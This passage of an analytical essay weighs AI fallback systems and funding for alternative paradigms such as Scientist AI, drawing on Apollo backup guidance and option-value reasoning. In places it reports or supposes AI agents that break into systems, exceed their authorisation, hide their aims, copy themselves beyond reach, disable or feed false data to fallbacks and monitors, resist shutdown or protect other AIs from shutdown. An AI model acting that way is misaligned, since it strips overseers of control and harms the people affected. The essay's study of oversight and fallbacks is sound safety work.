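A backup's simplicity can matter more than how much it differs from the main system. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, reports Sha's finding that splitting a development budget to get diversity can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how the parts fit together. The usual formula for the probability of completing a mission of length *t* without a failure is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the failure rate (University of Illinois, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*). Suppose, for illustration, that a program's failure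 rate over one mission is its complexity divided by the effort spent on it, and that the total effort is 10 units.

| How engineers spend the effort | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One program of complexity 1 | 9.5 per cent |
| Three such programs that share the effort and vote | 16.7 per cent |
| One such program with 8 units, and a trusted core a tenth as complex with 2 | 0.6 per cent |

The last two figures assume independent failures, and the last also assumes that the switch always works. But even if the core failed only on missions where the main program failed too, the chance of losing both would be 4.9 per cent, about half the single program's chance of failure.

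This is a problem for most alternative AI paradigms, because a less capable system is not necessarily simple. A three-year-old language model is much less capable than a new one, but nobody can verify either of them. Scientist AI would also be a large neural network. Formally verified systems come closest to what Sha had in mind, followed by the rule-based part of a neurosymbolic system.

### The backup on the Apollo lunar module

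NASA gave the lunar module, which carried two astronauts down to the Moon, a second guidance system in case the main one failed. Under the ground rules listed in *Apollo Experience Report* (Kurten, 1975), this Abort Guidance System had to be able to return the crew to the command module in orbit, either from the Moon's surface or from a failed descent, but it did not have to be able to complete a landing.

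NASA first planned a device that would follow a stored sequence of steering commands. In 1964 it decided that the lunar module must be able to reach the command module without outside help, so it replaced the device with a small computer that had 4,096 words of memory. The computer, its sensors and its keypad together weighed about 28 kilograms.

The backup's requirements depended on the Moon's terrain and the module's fuel supply, so a better main computer would not have changed them. The first engine burn had to put the module into an orbit that stayed at least 9,144 metres up, because some lunar mountains were 8,839 metres high. The backup then had to bring the module within 9.3 kilometres of the command module, about where the final braking for docking began, with a velocity error of less than 9 metres per second.

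On Apollo 11, the main system flew the lunar module and the backup only ran calculations alongside it. After take-off from the Moon, the backup calculated the highest point of the orbit as 86.3 kilometres, and the main system calculated it as 87.6. Tracking stations on Earth measured 89.1, so the backup was less accurate but close enough to get the crew home.

A backup can also be useful in ways its designers did not plan. According to Centauri Dreams (2019), a blog about space exploration, the Apollo 13 crew used the lunar module's backup guidance system for most of the journey back to Earth, including two course corrections. The main system needed water to cool its gyroscopes, and the crew had little to spare. A trailing AI system that needs far less computing power could have a similar advantage if a disaster made electricity or chips scarce.

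NASA also required the crew to abandon the landing if either the main or the backup guidance system failed, because one more failure could strand them. A hospital that followed the same rule would stop relying on its main AI for critical work whenever its fallback was out of order.

### What a fallback needs, and whether AI allows it

People have to notice a failure while there is still time to act, which is difficult even in ordinary engineering. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) complain that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't account for the deadline for bringing a system back on course. The car's monitor can calculate a stopping distance, but nobody has a similar formula for how close a company is to losing control of an agent.

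Some AI failures, such as a run of wrong drug doses, are easy to spot, but an agent that hides its aims may give no sign of them until it acts. Even an open attack can take days to trace. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in of 11 to 13 July 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The delay was not disastrous in that case, but a more capable agent could do a lot of harm in a week.

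Recovery also has to be possible when the fallback takes over. If the road is wet and the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 50 metres to stop, and a monitor still set for 40 will switch too late. With AI, the point of no return can shift too. A hospital may be able to go back to a weaker system this year, but not after it has dismissed the staff who know how to do the work that system can't. And if an agent has copied itself to computers nobody can find, a fallback can take over its job but can't remove the copies.

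The fallback has to be ready before anyone needs it. NASA's contractors delivered the first Apollo backup unit 22 months after the contract, although the plan had allowed a year for the whole development. In lunar orbit, the crew switched on the backup, tested its gyroscopes for at least 25 minutes, checked its memory and compared its readings with the main system's. An AI fallback would need a finished model, computers to run it, access to the right records and staff who had practised using it, and a university prototype has at most the model.

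Switching to a fallback system can itself be dangerous. On Apollo 10, the lunar module suddenly swung round as it shed its lower stage because the crew had earlier selected a backup mode that pointed the craft at the command module. Staff who have never practised switching AI systems could make similar mistakes, such as assuming that the fallback checks for drug interactions when it doesn't.

Finally, the main system must not be able to disable or corrupt the fallback. Sha requires this protection for both the trusted controller and the switching software, and his group planned to put the controller on its own chip, where operating system faults couldn't reach it. The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone that keeps a minimal set of flight software in a separate, secure environment, so it can still fly home when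 a cyber-attack shuts down the main flight controller.

An AI agent makes this condition much harder to meet. An agent with an administrator's password could delete or alter the fallback or switch off the monitor. It could also give the fallback false data. The Apollo backup normally took its starting position and direction from the main system, so it could inherit an error. On Apollo 11, an error of 0.087 degrees in the direction it received put its sideways velocity off by 2.7 metres per second. A company could keep an AI fallback on separate machines that the agent can't reach, but it would have to do so before it had any reason to distrust the agent.

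These conditions limit what a fallback can do in each situation:

| Situation | What a fallback can do |
|---|---|
| A regulator recalls a model that failed a safety test | Take over much of the work |
| A supplier cuts off access | Take over much of the work, if users can run it themselves |
| An agent breaks into another company and its operators stop it | Keep services going during the investigation |
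| An agent has spread to unknown computers | Keep some services going, but not remove the copies |
| AI systems control vital infrastructure and nobody can switch them off | Nothing |

In the first three situations people are still in control, so the fallback mostly saves money and keeps services running. It makes a catastrophe less likely only if having it leads people to switch off a dangerous system sooner.

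### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, so a more capable model followed the pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks.

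OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. AP reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

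These cases show that companies will sometimes withhold a system, but they are weak evidence that anyone needs a substitute from another paradigm. OpenAI's customers missed an upgrade to a model that had come out only weeks earlier. The companies that paused mainly lost time against competitors, and they can't recover that time by using a weaker system from another paradigm.

A recall of a model that millions of people already use would be a better test. Businesses would depend on it, and customers as well as the developer would push to keep it running.

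### Whether a substitute makes a halt cheaper

Suppose a frontier system is worth *V* a month to its users, a substitute provides a share *σ* of that value, and a halt lasts *T* months. The halt then costs users (1 − *σ*)*VT*. If it would prevent a disaster that would cost *L*, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of that disaster is above

(1 − *σ*)*VT* / *L*

As an invented example, suppose that halting a frontier system would cost £10 billion a month for three months, and that a disaster would cost £10 trillion. A government without a substitute should order the halt if the chance of disaster is above 0.3 per cent. With a substitute that provides 80 per cent of the system's value, that threshold falls to 0.06 per cent. The government could therefore act on much weaker evidence, which matters because conclusive evidence of a dangerous aim may come too late.

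A regulator's threat to halt a model is also more credible if the halt would be less disruptive. A developer may ignore the threat if it thinks hospitals and banks could not manage without its model for a week. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that governments would find it much easier to regulate if someone had demonstrated a safe way to build competent AI. He meant a system that could compete with the frontier, so his argument is weaker for one that trails by years. In the earlier comparison of time horizons, a system three years behind could manage only tasks of a few minutes, so it would replace little of a frontier agent's office work.

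The formula leaves out the developer's fear of losing to a rival and a government's fear of losing to another country. Giving users a substitute reduces neither fear. A fallback could also make people less careful. If a ministry believes it can always switch back, it may give a frontier agent more access than it otherwise would. The fallback would then make halts less disruptive but also more likely to be needed.

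### Older models as a rival

The obvious substitute for a withdrawn frontier model is its predecessor. The developer has already paid for it, customers know how to use it, and it can run on the same computers. It also has a record of real use, which a new paradigm lacks. Boeing's choice of the 747's rules for the 777 supports using old, familiar technology as much as it supports using simple technology.

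Apollo's experience supports the same conclusion. Kurten concludes that NASA underestimated the work of training crews on a backup that differed from the main system. The backup was meant to be simple to operate, but it grew increasingly complicated, and it had too little memory to use the same keypad codes as the main computer. The report recommends that future designers first consider building redundancy into the main system instead of adding a separate, different backup.

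That advice works less well for AI models, because a spare copy shares the original's flaws. The value of older models as backups depends on how often the reason for withdrawing the newest model would also rule them out.

Suppose an older model provides 80 per cent of the frontier's value and a system from another paradigm provides 40 per cent. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the older models must be withdrawn too, the alternative adds only 2 percentage points to the value users can expect to keep. If the chance is 50 per cent, it adds 20 points.

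Many withdrawals are unlikely to create a need for an alternative paradigm. If a new model is too good at hacking, or plans well enough to get round its safeguards, its predecessor may be safe because it is weaker. If a court closes one company, users can turn to another company's model. An alternative paradigm is most useful when the problem comes from how all these models learn, such as a hidden trigger in training data that several generations shared. Even then, an older model with the same bad tendency may be too weak to do much harm, and people might reasonably keep using it for limited jobs.

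Dung and Mai give resistance to shutdown as an example of a problem that could affect the whole paradigm. They say it is unclear whether, or when, current training will produce AIs that resist being shut down. If this became a major problem, they think having a training method in reserve that made such resistance less likely would be a significant advantage. They mention Elliott Thornley's proposal for POST agents, which are designed not to resist shutdown.

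But a training method can't take over a hospital's work the next morning. Somebody would first have to use it to train a capable system, test the result and connect it to the hospital's records. Until then, the hospital would have to rely on an older model, ordinary software or its own staff.

### Buyers who value reliability

A fallback is more likely to be ready if somebody already uses it every day. An 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Bengio whether a safer but less capable Scientist AI could find buyers, and suggested armed forces and banks, since many organisations hesitate to use agents where one bad action could be disastrous. Bengio agreed that the early versions would probably go to such fields, where he said demand for reliability is highest and any loss of capability would hurt sales least.

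Sales of this kind would pay for much of what a fallback needs, including trained staff, working connections to other software and a record of real use. They would also put safer systems where a failure could do great harm, not only with the low-risk buyers who might otherwise switch first.

Bengio was predicting demand for a product that did not yet exist. The safety argument for Scientist AI is about hidden aims, while a bank may worry more about ordinary mistakes. A system that gives honest probabilities would help with mistakes too, because the bank could pass uncertain cases to its staff. But a bank would want to see a low error rate in its own work before it trusted any theorem about the system.

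Armies are a harder market because a general who expects the enemy to use frontier AI may accept less reliability in return for speed, at least in combat. Maintenance and supply are more promising, because mistakes there have serious consequences and few decisions must be made in seconds. A bank could divide its work in a similar way, using the more reliable system for payments and a frontier model for research. If a regulator recalled the frontier model, the bank could still process payments while its research stopped.

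## Keeping a paradigm alive so that it can be scaled later

Most alternative paradigms can't yet take over anybody's work, but a funder may still want to keep one going in case people need it later. Funding it works like buying a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. Someone who pays £1,000 for the right to buy a field for £100,000 loses only the £1,000 if the field turns out to be contaminated. With a paradigm, the small payment covers researchers, code and modest experiments, and the large one, which may never be needed, covers training at full scale. Option value is the value of having that choice, whether or not anyone ever uses it.

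### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering an alternative paradigm, with these invented figures:

- Research costs £100 million and takes four years.
- Scaling up afterwards costs £20 billion and takes two more years.
- There is a 10 per cent chance that the frontier paradigm will need replacing, and the government will know by the end of year four.
- There is a 10 per cent chance that the alternative works at full scale.
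- If it works in time, it prevents £1 trillion of damage.
- After some deadline it is worthless, because the damage can no longer be prevented. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten years.

The government scales up only if it needs the alternative and the deadline hasn't passed by year four, which has a 60 per cent chance. The chance that the deadline falls after year six, when the system would be ready, is 40 per cent. Before the cost of the research, the option is therefore worth

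0.1 × (0.4 × 0.1 × £1,000 billion − 0.6 × £20 billion) = £2.8 billion

Subtracting the £100 million for research leaves £2.7 billion, even though the alternative has only a 0.4 per cent chance of ever preventing the damage. If the government had to commit to the full £20 billion at the start, it would expect to lose about £16 billion. The research is worth funding because the government can decide on the larger spending later, when it knows more.

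The result changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Net value of the option |
|---|---|
| None | £2.7 billion |
| Research takes six years instead of four | £1.1 billion |
| Chance of working at full scale is 5 per cent | £0.7 billion |
| Chance of working at full scale is 3 per cent or less | −£0.1 billion |
| Deadline certain to fall within six years | −£0.1 billion |

The most important assumption is that the government will know whether it needs the alternative. If frontier systems hid their aims well enough that nobody could tell by year four whether it was needed, scaling it up would cost more than it could be expected to save, so the government would never do it and the research money would be wasted. Better ways of detecting dangerous aims would therefore make the option more valuable.

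A large enough possible loss can make almost any research look worthwhile, so a funder also has to ask what else the money could do. Rob Wiblin raised a version of this question with Bengio in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said many safety researchers think that fixing the worst faults in current systems might cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent. A perfect alternative would then remove only the last 10 points, a quarter as much. Bengio answered that people can do both, and that a safe alternative would cost a fraction of what companies now spend to develop. That is a fair answer about money, but the two approaches also compete for a limited number of skilled researchers.

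### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks, now the leading paradigm, are the strongest precedent for keeping a trailing one alive. For decades most computer scientists doubted that they would ever do much, and funding came and went. The first programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), on AI and robotics, began in 1983 and ran for about a decade, according to CIFAR's *40 years*. Geoffrey Hinton, who became the best-known advocate of neural networks, has said he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship.

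CIFAR's support for the work lapsed in the mid-1990s. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) reports that Hinton, Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a new programme in 2004, which Hinton led for ten years. CIFAR put in about $10 million over those ten years, when almost no other organisation would back the idea.

That money helped keep a scattered group of researchers in contact. According to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award given to Hinton*, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio began meeting regularly and discussed unpublished ideas with a few others before an annual conference in Vancouver. In 2005 the programme held a week-long summer school for 28 participants. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men’s Dreams* lists Richard Sutton, who later wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, among the other researchers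 CIFAR supported while neural networks were out of fashion.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival. Large technology companies then hired many of the researchers and paid to scale up the method, an option that Canadian taxpayers had helped to keep open.

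### Whether the precedent transfers

A paradigm meant to prevent a catastrophe has to be ready before the catastrophe, but neural networks had no such deadline. Twenty-five years passed between Hinton's fellowship and the ImageNet result, and another ten would have delayed some useful products without making the method worthless. The long wait also gave the field time to get through a gap in its funding. CIFAR's money stopped for about a decade, but Canada's science research council, NSERC, funded basic research in the field too, and a University of Toronto presentation dates that funding from 1987 to 2017. Neural networks also had some commercial use by the late 1990s, when banks were using LeCun's to read cheques.

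The decisive experiment was also cheap. Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained their network in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Grok 4's training run used about 300 million times as much computation, even assuming both cards ran at top speed throughout. LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany is more than 20 times what CIFAR gave, before adjusting for inflation. But CIFAR's researchers could beat the best systems of their day with equipment a student could buy, while LawZero can't afford the equipment it would need to beat today's.

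An alternative paradigm such as Scientist AI might move from a promising small result to a large system much faster than neural networks did, because it could use chips, software and text that already exist. Hinton's group had to wait for other people to develop suitable chips and collect enough labeled pictures.

Neural networks are also a precedent picked because they succeeded. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, spent far more on computers designed for logical reasoning than CIFAR spent on neural networks, and those computers never became a leading way to build AI. Nobody has a full list of the paradigms that funders kept alive without success, so we can't infer from neural networks how often such bets succeed. Their history does show that experts can be wrong about a trailing paradigm for a very long time, and that a few researchers with steady jobs can keep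 one going.

### How an early lead can settle the choice

Waiting may also do harm, because a technology that gets ahead early can stay ahead even if a rival would have been better. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model of this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But every purchase makes the purchased technology more attractive to the next buyer, because engineers learn from using it and other firms make parts for it.

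Suppose each buyer values their favourite of two technologies, A and B, at 10 more than the other, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value. Buyers choose their favourite until one technology is more than 10 purchases ahead. If A gains that lead, even people who prefer B buy A, so the lead keeps growing. When buyers arrive at random, one technology is certain to gain such a lead eventually, but which one does is a matter of chance.

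Early support is also cheaper in the model, because the subsidy needed grows with A's lead. When A leads by 12, a government has to pay just over 2 to get someone who prefers B to buy it, and when A leads by 110, it has to pay just over 100.

Robin Cowan applied this reasoning to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most of the world's reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan reports that many people considered this design inferior to its rivals, which used heavy water or gas. But the US Navy had chosen it for submarines and paid to develop it, so it had a long head start when a market for civilian power stations appeared. By the time the other designs were ready to compete, power companies and manufacturers had committed to it. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors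 and still runs them, so a determined government can keep an alternative in use, but Canada's design didn't displace ordinary-water reactors as the leader.

It is hard to prove that the rivals would have been better, since nobody built them in the same numbers. The comparison fits some AI paradigms better than others. A neurosymbolic design that needs unusual chips and its own software is in much the same position as the gas-cooled reactor. Scientist AI, by contrast, can use most of what the industry has already built. Companies would still have to spare staff and attention for it, but that kind of lock-in could end quickly if a good result persuaded them.

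### LawZero's plan

In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin dates to 16 April 2026, Bengio described how he hopes to get such a result. LawZero would start with two kinds of experiment. One is the small-model comparison that would measure the safety tax and could also show whether the new objective makes a model more honest.

The other is to retrain a larger existing model, probably a version that has not yet been through reinforcement learning. The researchers would measure deception at intervals during training, and he hopes the measurements will keep improving. The resulting model would be much more capable than the small ones, but his mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

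If both kinds of experiment succeed, he hopes that companies, governments or philanthropists will pay the billions needed to train a full-scale model from scratch. He wants LawZero to have an "anytime answer", meaning something useful to offer whenever time runs out, with stronger guarantees if there is more time. The plan therefore starts with a guardrail and ends with the agent that has the strongest guarantees, which he said might take "more years than months".

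Money for the early steps has arrived faster than it usually does for alternative paradigms, but nobody has promised the billions needed for the later ones. In April Bengio expected government support to bring LawZero's funds into the hundreds of millions fairly soon, and Canada and Germany made their commitment five months later. In July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing time for training and testing parts of the system. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, two Canadian data centre companies will help build its dedicated computing centre.

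The plan is sensible because each step costs much less than the next and can give a reason to stop. If small Scientist AI models deceive people as often as ordinary ones, no government should pay for a large one. A good result would be harder to interpret, since small experiments provide little evidence about how a method will scale. LawZero would strengthen its case by announcing in advance which results would lead it to abandon the plan.

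### Who might pay for the gamble

Wiblin suggested to Bengio that a company losing the current race might bet on Scientist AI. If OpenAI or Anthropic moved a fifth of its staff to the idea and it failed, the company would fall behind its main competitor. A company already far behind has less to lose and could leap ahead if the idea worked. Bengio called this "plausible", but neither named such a company.

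Suppose a bet on the alternative gives any company a 5 per cent chance of leading the industry. A company with a 40 per cent chance of leading by current methods would have little reason to switch, while one with a 1 per cent chance would gain a lot. But trailing companies have a less risky option, which is to copy ideas and train on frontier models' answers. They can then stay within months of the leaders and still sell a good product. A company might also adopt Scientist AI for its capability and then drop the training restrictions that make it safe, such as the ban on choosing the version that users liked best.

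Bengio was more interested in a coalition of perhaps ten governments that would fund the most advanced AI together, possibly working with companies, under a treaty they could verify without having to trust each other. They would promise to develop AI safely, to share the benefits, and not to use it to dominate other countries. With ten governments in charge, one that turned bad would find it harder to take control.

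Wiblin objected that such a coalition could oppress the countries outside it, that one member could still seize power, and that governments don't always represent their people. He also noted that companies, unlike governments, don't have armies. Bengio replied that the coalition should start with democracies, write its commitments clearly and eventually admit the whole world. His reply addresses the worry about bad intentions at the start better than the worry about what governments might do once they have the technology.

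Canada and Germany already cooperate in this way on a small scale. In February 2026 they signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to work with trusted partners (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September they jointly funded LawZero. That week Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a world body independent of the companies to oversee AI, TVN24 reports. Jointly funding a research laboratory is still a much smaller commitment than ten governments sharing control of a frontier system.

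Bengio also thinks safer technology would give middle powers "a card to trade" in international negotiations. He cited Carney's warning that countries without a seat at the table end up on the menu. Such a trade could work if the United States or China wanted to use AI where it didn't trust its own models, and the coalition could offer something more reliable.

A safety method gives the middle powers bargaining leverage only if they can withhold it. LawZero has published its mathematical argument, and Bengio calls safety a global public good. If the method works, withholding it from the countries with the most dangerous systems would leave everyone at risk, including the middle powers. They could bargain more easily with things that are harder to copy, such as a trained model, skilled engineers or a large market that admits only systems meeting their standard.

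### The objection that it arrives too late

Critics think frontier AI is advancing so fast, and has become so expensive to match, that Scientist AI "risks arriving too late to matter", in Wiblin's summary. The earlier estimates support them, since Scientist AI would trail the frontier by more than three years on LawZero's new budget, and the lag would keep growing if the budget stayed fixed.

Bengio replied that even a 1 per cent chance of everybody dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try a promising method, even one that might fail. He thought it foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. He also argued that Scientist AI is close enough to existing designs that it would not take a decade. An early guardrail, he said, could reduce the risk somewhat and give researchers more time.

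The high stakes are a reason to fund the research, but they don't make it any faster. They are equally a reason to fund every other proposal with some chance of working, so they don't help a funder choose between them. The similarity to existing designs is a better reason because it could shorten the step from small experiments to a large system, although that system would still need billions in funding.

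Bengio's point about the guardrail is the strongest, because a guardrail could postpone the deadline. In the worked example, a two-year delay would raise the option's value from £2.7 billion to £4.3 billion. But companies would have to install the guardrail, and Wiblin doubted that they could even pay attention to good experimental results at their current pace. Bengio shared the concern and said the best LawZero could do was give them strong enough evidence.

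Speed and safety also conflict in the plan. A retrained model could arrive soon but would lack the guarantee, and the version with the guarantee needs a full training run that nobody has funded. So Bengio has a good answer to his critics on the guardrail, which could be ready in time to help. On the full-scale system, the critics are probably right unless frontier development slows down or a major company or government funds the system within the next few years.

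### What the work yields if nobody scales it

Some of LawZero's results would be useful even if no one ever trained a large Scientist AI. LawZero plans to release the software that prepares its training data by marking each statement as a claim or a fact, and other developers could use it to train their own models. Engineers label each source as a whole, such as a database of checked proofs, so nobody has to judge millions of statements. The Gates Foundation's grant is for new benchmarks and algorithms, according to Hemmadi, and a good test of honesty works on any company's model.

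The experiments could also help settle where dangerous behaviour comes from. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain by rewards, because the model gains nothing obvious from it, and thinks models learn it by imitating people. Wiblin had expected the greater danger to come from training models to be agents. Comparing small models that differ only in how they learn from text could test Bengio's explanation, and the answer would matter to every company that trains language models.

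A clear failure would also be informative. If the new objective didn't make small models more honest, governments could spend the money elsewhere, and developers would know that changing what a model learns to predict wasn't enough to solve the problem.

### If the paradigm catches up

A full-scale Scientist AI would be a frontier system with its own dangers. Its makers could not assume it would behave as well as the smaller models before it. It would need the same outside testing, protection against theft and limits on use as any other system of similar ability. Bengio accepts that it could also be misused, since someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to "fend for yourself".

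A funder should include this risk when deciding whether to buy the option. Suppose a successful alternative in the worked example had a one-in-five chance of causing as much damage as it prevented. The option's value would fall from £2.7 billion to £1.9 billion. It would still be worth buying, but the government would need to test the system independently before using it and keep the power to stop it afterwards.
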